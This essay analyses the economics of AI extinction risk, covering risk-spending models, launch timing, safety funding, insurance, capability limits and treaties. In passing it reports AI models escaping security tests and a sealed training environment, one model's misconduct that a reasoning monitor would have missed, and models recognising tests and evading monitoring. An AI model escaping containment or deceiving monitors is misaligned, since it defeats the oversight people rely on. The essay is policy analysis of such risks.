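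The paradox holds if the danger never ends. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives humanity about 1,000 years on average, and permanently cutting that risk by a tenth adds about 111 more. At a yearly risk of 1%, the same one-tenth cut adds only 11. But if the danger comes once and then passes, a higher p makes a one-tenth cut more valuable, as in Jones's rule. Growiec and Prettner give a good reason to doubt that frightened people will fund projects with distant benefits, but their argument doesn't justify neglecting a danger that may arrive within ten years and that safety work could reduce before then.

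### Paying to prevent several catastrophes

AI is one of several dangers that might justify large sums, and governments can't simply add the sums together. Martin and Pindyck argued in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that even if preventing each of several catastrophes is worth its cost on its own, society should not necessarily prevent them all.

The most a society would pay to remove an extinction risk with probability p is pλ / (1 + pλ) of a year's consumption. With λ at 180, that is 64% for a 1% risk. For two such risks, adding the answers would give 128%, which is more than people have. The most they would pay to remove both is 78%, because the first payment leaves them poorer.

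Suppose that removing either risk costs 40% of a year's consumption. Either project alone is justified, because 40% is well below the 64% it is worth. Removing both would cost 80%, which is more than the 78% they are worth together, so people would be better off doing nothing than paying for both. The best choice is to pay for one. If one agency were responsible for pandemics and another for AI, each could assess its own project correctly and the two could still end up funding both.

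Other risks can also reduce the value of protection against AI. Someone with a 50% chance of dying in a nuclear war gets only half as much from that protection, because they may not live to benefit from it. Preventing the war would double the protection's value to them.

These interactions are large only when the sums or the risks are large. If η is 2 and a country already spends 1% of its consumption on preventing pandemics, spending another dollar on AI safety reduces its utility by about 2% more than it would without the pandemic spending. For budgets of that size, uncertainty about what the money would achieve matters far more than the interaction.

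## The case for accepting some risk to gain the benefits

Jones's spending model does not settle whether companies should build advanced AI at all. Supporters of building it have two serious arguments. The first is that about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could cure diseases and reverse ageing might save many of them, so delay means more deaths. The second is that a richer world can afford more safety, so growth may protect people in the long run even if the technology behind it is dangerous.

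### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) treats the use of AI as a trade-off between growth and survival. In the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. Jones made up the 1% and chose 10% as a deliberately optimistic figure. People decide how many years to run the AI, then switch it off and keep the level of consumption they have reached.

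Running it for one more year raises consumption by 10% in every later year, but adds a 1% chance of losing all those years. People should therefore continue until

value of a year of life = g / p

Here g is the growth rate, p is the yearly chance of extinction, and the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the example g/p is 10. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six years' consumption, which is less than 10, so the trade is worthwhile at first. It gets worse as people get richer, because extra consumption is worth less to them and life is worth more. The table shows where they should stop accepting the risk.

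| η | Years of running AI | Consumption rises to | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At η = 1, the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. At η = 2, the value is 7C − 1, where C is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it reaches 10 when C is only 1.57.

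If the yearly risk is 2%, g/p is only 5, and the average American should never switch the AI on, whatever their η. Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. At η = 2, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would still accept the 2% risk.

In the model, all growth stops when people switch off the AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, instead lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. People would then get some of the gains without the AI, so they have less reason to take the risk. In one case, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

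### One gamble, and what longer lives do to it

Jones's second model is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. In it, AI either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. The table shows the largest p worth accepting, both in this case and in the extreme case where AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
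|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The limits fall so sharply because utility has a ceiling when η is above 1. At η = 2, if death scores 0 and life today scores 6, no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death in exchange for greater wealth. Ordinary growth would also take people part of the way to 7, which halves the limit to about 7%.

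Longer life doesn't run into this ceiling. Take η = 2 and 10% growth. Jones discounts future utility by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and by another 1% for the yearly death rate. The total value of the future is then

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342

The first term is what people would get if they were always at the ceiling, and the second is how far they fall short of it, which shrinks faster when growth is faster. AI is worth the risk if (1 − p) × 342 is more than 325, so p must be below 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the value with AI becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the limit rises to 29%. Cutting the death rate by only a tenth would raise the limit from 4.9% to 9.7%.

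Halving the death rate in this model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which is optimistic. The model also assumes that AI causes the whole improvement, although medicine would probably have made some progress without it. And it assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk. Other assumptions can lower the limits much further, to 0.28% in Growiec and Prettner's analysis.

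### What a delay costs

Nick Bostrom has long warned about extinction, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that high risks are often worth taking for the sake of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to dangerous heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so p must be below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. Much of the difference from Jones comes from discounting. Putting a 1,400-year life into Jones's equation, with η = 2 and 10% growth, gives a limit of about 50%,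 because a planner who discounts the future by 1% a year gives very little weight to years of life centuries from now.

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces p by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when p has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, m1 is the rate after a successful launch, and k is how fast research shrinks p. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the resulting best delays if p shrinks by 10% a year: none for a starting risk of 5%, eight months for 20%, and nine years for 50%.

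These delays are too short because the model overstates the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m0, at one in 40, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population, since most people are too young to be in much danger of dying soon. At that rate, p should fall to about 6% before launch instead of 19%, and the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years, or somewhat less if we allow for people ageing in the meantime.

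Bostrom advises moving quickly towards a system capable enough to be superintelligent, then perhaps pausing before deploying it. He expects researchers to learn most about safety when they can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, then 5%, which makes the best pause about 16 months. The rates are invented, and the plan works only if people can study the system without losing control of it. That is a big assumption, given that several companies' models broke out of security tests in the summer of 2026.

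### Why going faster might be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that concern for humanity's survival is usually a reason to speed up technological progress. In their first model, the yearly risk of extinction depends only on how advanced technology is, so the total risk depends on how long people spend at each dangerous level.

Suppose technology will pass through three stages of 25 years each, with yearly extinction risks of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.2%, and then become safe. The total chance of extinction is about 18%. If each stage lasts half as long and the yearly risks stay the same, the chance falls to 9.5%. Stopping forever at the first stage would make extinction certain eventually, because the 0.1% yearly risk would never end. If no later stage is safe either, extinction is eventually certain however fast technology advances.

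Going faster also brings the danger forward. In this example, it raises the chance of extinction in the next 25 years from 2.5% to about 7%. A person who cares mostly about the next few decades could reasonably prefer the slower path, unless the technology would benefit them greatly in that time.

The second model explains why the risk might eventually fall. Here people can give up some consumption to be safer, and the yearly risk is proportional to

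A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people take. The model assumes that β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, the risk doubles if technology doubles and people consume all they can. If they keep consumption where it was, x halves and the risk falls by half. Poor societies take the extra consumption because they need it. As they grow richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they choose safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern proposed for pollution. It falls fast enough only if η is high enough, so the same aversion to risk that makes Jones's planner refuse gambles makes this one give up consumption for safety.

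The result may not hold for AI, because it assumes that all technology speeds up together. If AI advances faster but the tools for controlling it arrive no sooner, the acceleration can increase total risk, and in one of their examples it makes extinction certain. Bad enough policy can also reverse the result, and Jones doubts that companies will hold back enough on their own.

The most serious exception is danger that comes from inventing something rather than from living with it. If each major invention carries a one-time risk of catastrophe, working faster only brings that risk forward, while stopping avoids it. A superintelligence that developers must get right on the first try would pose this kind of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of the paper, conclude that some positive rate of growth, possibly a high one, usually minimises the risk. Faster growth makes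 people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which it makes them richer but less safe. Nobody knows whether AI puts growth above or below that rate.

Economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). Jones cites them as showing that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are partly irreversible. For example, suppose a technology is worth 1,000 if it works but has a 5% chance of doing irreversible harm worth 10,000. Adopting it now is worth 450 on average. If waiting a year reduces the benefit by 50 but reveals whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth about 900. If people could stop the harm after losing only 100, adopting now would be worth 945, which is more than waiting. The case for delay therefore depends on the harm being irreversible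 and on people learning something useful before it happens.

### Slowing AI or paying for safety

Sunstein's objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action also applies to a ban on AI. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could push research into military or secret programmes, lead to a worldwide surveillance system, or never end. Chips could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it is lifted. Anyone who demands proof that superintelligence is safe could demand the same of a ban, and nobody could prove that a ban is safe.

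In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defends narrower principles. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic, they should take special care to avoid it, while counting the costs of their precautions and any new dangers they create.

Spending on safety easily meets this standard. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, society has wasted some money. The main exception is research that also makes AI more capable, which could bring the danger closer.

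Some ways of slowing AI also fit Sunstein's principles. Giving governments the means to halt a training run, or agreeing in advance to pause when a system fails certain tests, keeps an option open while giving up little. An indefinite ban is much harder to justify, because it may never be lifted and the loss to people who die waiting for a cure is irreversible. It would be justified if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, since a ban would then sacrifice few benefits. At the probabilities most forecasters give, the principles support spending now, but slowing down only where more money can't replace time, as when researchers need months to study a new system.

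### Who may impose the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom that a heart patient decides only for themselves, while a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and people's actual preferences. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand-year life.

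Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work and that his models alone don't support any policy. He could add that someone dying of cancer hasn't consented to a delay. But most people think it worse to expose others to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an old one, which favours Häggström's position. A vote would still leave losers on both sides, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from faster AI development, while young and comfortable people would lose less by waiting.

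Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, worries about a different group of decision-makers. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that some people at AI companies are utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing no matter whose it is. They might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge, but employees who think AI would make better decisions still release a system that can take over. He calls this an "insider threat" and thinks the government should eventually block it.

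Hendrycks's evidence that such people exist in large numbers is thin. It consists mostly of personal ties to effective altruism, a movement influenced by utilitarianism, and Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. But *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is an example of the reasoning he fears. It tentatively concludes that, if only total wellbeing matters, the value of work on alignment is very uncertain and may be close to zero.

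Utilitarians can reply that a misaligned AI would pursue whatever aims its training produced, and would have no reason to fill the universe with happy minds. They should therefore want AI to be aligned, and many of them have spent years trying to prevent extinction. This is a good answer to the risk of accidental misalignment, but it doesn't address the risk of an AI successfully aligned with utilitarian values, which is part of what Hendrycks fears. He proposes Eigenism, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of those one is more closely connected to. That protects humans from replacement, but it could also excuse favouring one's own nation or race.

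Hendrycks is probably wrong to put so much of the blame on utilitarianism, because ordinary self-interest can also justify large gambles. Bostrom's 97% comes entirely from what living people stand to gain. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. An ageing executive who hopes to live for centuries has a reason to hurry even without any theory about the wellbeing of machines. Removing utilitarians from AI companies would leave that motive in place, so outside limits on what any company may launch would do more good.

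### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Suppose only living people count, and success would give each of them 1,400 years of life. If the launch were delayed by a year, 0.76% of them would lose that chance. The delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the probability of failure by roughly two-thirds of a percentage point.

| p if launched now | p must fall within a year to | Share of the risk removed |
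|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4% | 6% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 69% |
| 0.4% | impossible | |

Someone who puts p at 10% should therefore accept a year's delay for quite modest progress on safety, while someone who puts it at 0.4% should not accept one at all.

These thresholds assume an enormous, immediate medical benefit. If half the people who died during the delay would have died anyway because new treatments take years to test and distribute, the required reduction is about half as large. If AI brings 10% growth but doesn't lengthen lives, the required reduction in Jones's model at η = 2 is less than 0.2 percentage points, and limits on chips or experiments could keep growth below that rate. Counting ten future people for every living one would lower the requirement in the table to about 0.06 percentage points.

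Other assumptions favour speed. If a superintelligence would also prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, waiting does more harm than the table accounts for. If a delay lets a less careful developer take the lead, p may rise, in which case no delay is worthwhile. p will fall during a delay only if someone uses the time to make AI safer.

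## What precautionary investment could buy

Delay and money reduce risk only if they are used well. Jones had to guess how far spending would lower p, and once his units are corrected, the best amount to spend can fall to zero. We can't measure the effect of spending directly because we can't observe p, but we can examine what the money might buy, how each purchase would help, and whether anything similar has worked so far.

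### What people spend now

Any total depends on what counts as AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest based largely on public information, lists foundations and funds that make grants in the field. Its entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. They also use a broad definition of AI safety. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models.

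Companies publish less about their safety spending. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. If half of that goes to research and development, a 6% share is worth about $1.2 billion a year, before salaries. Government spending is harder to add up because it is spread across testing institutes, research grants and defence programmes. The table relies on guesses that governments spend half a billion dollars and that OpenAI, Google and Meta each spend as much on safety as Anthropic.

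| Spending in 2026 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: philanthropy | $1.8 billion | funders' plans and estimates |
| Safety: four large developers | about $5 billion | Anthropic's estimated safety compute, times four |
| Safety: governments | $0.5 billion | an allowance |
| AI capital spending | almost $1 trillion | Epoch AI |
| All spending on AI | $2.5 trillion | a forecast by the research firm Gartner, quoted in *Visualising AI spending* |

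On these figures, the world spends about $7 billion a year on AI safety, which is 0.7% of capital spending on AI and 0.3% of total AI spending. Philanthropic spending on safety is less than 1% of the $217.7 billion that generative AI firms raised in the first half of the year (S&P Global, 2026). Jones's more modest proposal, $100 billion a year for the United States alone, is about fourteen times current worldwide spending on safety.

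It isn't clear that the field could use that much. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that new philanthropic fortunes could support $37–100 billion a year of giving to all causes, and asks how much of it AI safety could spend well. The money may also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the main donors' wealth depends heavily on the value of AI companies, so a crash in that value would cut safety budgets. One commenter on the draft thought this might not matter much, since the money would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled.

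### Five candidates

| Measure | Useful even if the risk of extinction is negligible? |
|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Partly. Customers want systems that follow instructions, so firms would fund some of it anyway |
| Independent testing | Yes. It can also find bias, unreliability and help for criminals |
| Security | Yes. It also keeps out spies and ordinary thieves |
| Defence against pandemics | Yes. Natural outbreaks will continue |
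| Ability to slow or stop development | A little. Governments could halt a system that was doing lesser harm |

Alignment researchers try to give systems the aims their developers intended, and interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside them. Some of the useful work is ordinary engineering, such as repairing flawed training environments. Anthropic trains models by reward in thousands of simulated environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Interpretability could help show whether newer models really behave better or only recognise tests. A monitor that read a model's internal state might also catch misconduct like that of Mythos 5, which a monitor of written reasoning would have missed.

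*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% in a version that assumes greater danger. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. But the model assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger, which a sceptic would dispute.

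Testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. It has found things that developers missed, but the testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. When Anthropic redacted the October review, METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This promise would be much more useful if the company couldn't withdraw it after a bad result.

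Security protects the other precautions. If a thief copies a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), the developer's safeguards and any agreed pause no longer bind whoever has the copy. Good security also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out. Good evidence shows that specific defences stop specific attacks, and AISI and Anthropic tightened theirs after the summer's incidents. But a model can break into a hardened network for $168, so it is much less clear that defenders can keep up.

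Pandemic defences limit the harm from an engineered disease, whoever or whatever made it. Earlier detection, stockpiles of protective equipment and faster vaccine production don't depend on predicting how AI systems will behave, and Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year of the outbreak. This candidate therefore has the best supporting evidence, but it covers only one route to catastrophe, and a hostile superintelligence could choose another.

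The last candidate is the ability to slow or stop development. Two companies have recently shown that they can do this briefly. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sealed-off training environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model until at least January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more and says Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants time to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and this period could grow.

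Fourteen days is about a tenth of the time it has been taking for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. Such short pauses test the ability to stop more than they slow development. Nobody knows whether a company could stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

### Acting before the facts are in

Research takes years to produce results, so it has to start before anyone knows whether it is necessary. Whether starting early is a good bet depends on how much the research costs and how much less effective it would be if it started later.

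Suppose the danger is either imaginary, with p at zero, or real, with p at 10%. The first is nine times as likely, so p is 1% on average. A research programme costs $10 billion and has a 1% chance of halving p. Counting only the 340 million people in the United States, at $10 million a life, everyone's survival is worth $3,400 trillion. The programme is then worth

1% × ½ × 1% × $3,400 trillion = $170 billion

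or 17 times its cost. It would still break even if its chance of success were only one in 1,700.

Now suppose that in five years everyone will know whether the danger is real, and that it can't strike before then. Waiting saves money, because nine times out of ten nobody will need the research. But researchers who start late have less time, so assume their chance of success is only 0.5%. The table gives the average net gain for programmes that differ only in price.

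| Cost of the programme | Start now | Wait five years, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $160 billion | $84 billion |
| $100 billion | $70 billion | $75 billion |
| $200 billion | −$30 billion | $65 billion |

Cheap research should start at once. Delaying the $10 billion programme would be better only if the delay reduced the chance of success by less than about a twentieth. Very expensive measures can be worth postponing, even when the danger is grave, if they will still be available later.

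The example also gives a value for learning sooner whether the danger is real. If tests could reveal this today, society would buy the $200 billion programme only if it was needed, and would still have the full five years. The average gain would rise from $65 billion to $150 billion, so the early answer would be worth up to $85 billion. No real test is that decisive, but one that settled even a small part of the question could repay many times its cost. This is a strong argument for funding evaluators first.

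The weakest assumption is that the research has a 1% chance of halving p. This implies that the research is about fifty times as effective as the first $10 billion on Jones's baseline curve. At Jones's effectiveness, the programme would not be worth its cost. Nobody can verify either figure, so funders would do better to judge a programme by what it would deliver within two years than by its estimated effect on p.

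### Chip taxes, liability and insurance

Jones has suggested funding safety research with a tax on AI chips. If half of the almost $1 trillion of AI capital spending goes on chips, a 10% tax would raise nearly $50 billion a year, or somewhat less once companies bought fewer. That is about seven times current safety spending. The tax would do little to slow AI development. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a company that got 9% fewer chips for its money would fall only about three weeks behind. The tax would also burden harmless uses as much as dangerous ones, and might push data centres into countries without it.

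Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm by making it pay for the damage, but no company can pay more than it owns. A disaster that killed a million Americans would cost $10 trillion at the usual value of a life, which is more than any AI company is worth, and no one could sue after an extinction. Compulsory insurance would give companies some of that incentive before a disaster happens. Gabriel Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring it instead of letting developers choose their own safety auditors, because an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money.

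Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe for them to learn from. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks the US government has already solved a similar problem. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, created after the September 11 attacks, makes insurers estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer works out how much it, other insurers and the government would owe. The total for one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, was more than $240 billion.

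The programme costs $4–7 million a year. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and his co-authors want a similar exercise for AI disasters, which would show officials what could go wrong and which countermeasures they could take now.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An insurer's expected yearly loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss from each. An analyst who relies on history alone puts the expected number of events at zero for any new kind of catastrophe. If a scenario writer describes an attack that would cost $240 billion and an underwriter gives it a 1-in-200 chance each year, the expected loss becomes $1.2 billion a year. Carpenter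 and colleagues recommend that different people write the scenarios and estimate their likelihood. This could lower the estimated risk from implausible scenarios as well as draw attention to neglected ones.

In the terrorism exercise, insurers estimate how much they would lose in an attack, not how likely the attack is, so copying it would not produce an estimate of p. Insurers also cannot price extinction. The proposal is best suited to disasters that leave most people alive, which forecasters consider more likely than extinction.

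Copying the rest of the programme would be harder. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies points out in a comment on cyber insurance (FDD, 2026) that the terrorism programme restored a kind of cover that insurers had stopped selling. Insurers do sell cover for cyberattacks, but the problem is that many customers could claim at once. AI has the same problem if thousands of firms rely on one faulty model. Congress will soon have an occasion to consider this, because the terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027 unless lawmakers renew it, as the insurance broker Marsh told a House committee (Sartain, 2025).

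### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI continues to improve. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is already getting harder. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal lacks a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance, and a penalty.

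Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln q)

Here q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would forbid companies from training models below a certain score. The logarithm of perplexity is called pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

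Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but thinks loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems through rewards. The next table compares four OpenAI models on Anthropic's capability index, using figures from 凤凰网 and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

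| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | roughly equal to o3's | 127 |
| o1 | almost equal to GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly equal to GPT-4o's | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also objects that companies could raise a model's loss without weakening it. He adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned systems. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

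*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily companies could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing Z, however capable it is. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Researchers would also keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and a company that later broke it could use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because an imperfect standard gives companies something to improve and even a temporary slowdown provides more time.

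An alternative is to limit what companies do with their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and customers get about half. Companies would log every job, and Dean and Larsen think auditors could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The effect would wear off unless the cap kept tightening. If a company's compute quadrupled every year, 20% of it would be as much compute as the original 66% after about ten months.

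### Agreements between countries

A limit that binds only some countries may let the others take the lead. The first international steps have been weak. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could still be useful, since a developer that hears how another company's model escaped can check its own systems the same day.

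Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is very fast for a treaty, but at the pace METR measured up to this spring, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about sevenfold in that time.

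Felix Choussat's *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the United States and China could check compliance with a deal by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, although sceptics often say that checking would take technology nobody has. This access would probably catch most cheating at known companies, but not a secret military project. Both governments would have to let foreign inspectors see some of their most valuable secrets, so the obstacle is more political than technical.

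### Ways precautions could backfire

Safety research can make AI more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful, and so more profitable. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces how the technique became a standard part of machine learning. In Gan's model, committing to safety research before anyone knows how well it works has little downside unless that research also advances capability, so this objection is important. Funders can largely avoid the problem by favouring security, testing and pandemic defences. For rules that cap capability research, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful work as capability research, because wrongly restricting some safety work does less damage than leaving a loophole.

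Rivals may also free-ride. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Free-riding is a serious problem for slowing down, because a rival that carries on can take the lead. It is a much smaller problem for research, because a large country can gain enough from a good programme to pay for it alone, and it loses nothing when others read the results. Taxes and insurance requirements also put the same burden on every company in a country, so careful companies don't fall behind their domestic rivals.

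Finally, rules can entrench the firms that helped to write them. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Licences and compulsory audits do carry this risk, because they impose fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb and a start-up can't. Legislators can reduce the risk by exempting small firms, as the terrorism programme does for insurers that earn less than $10 million from the relevant business. A chip tax falls mostly on the largest buyers. A ceiling on capability restricts the leading company first and gives the others time to catch up, so it would entrench the leaders only if they could decide who may exceed it.
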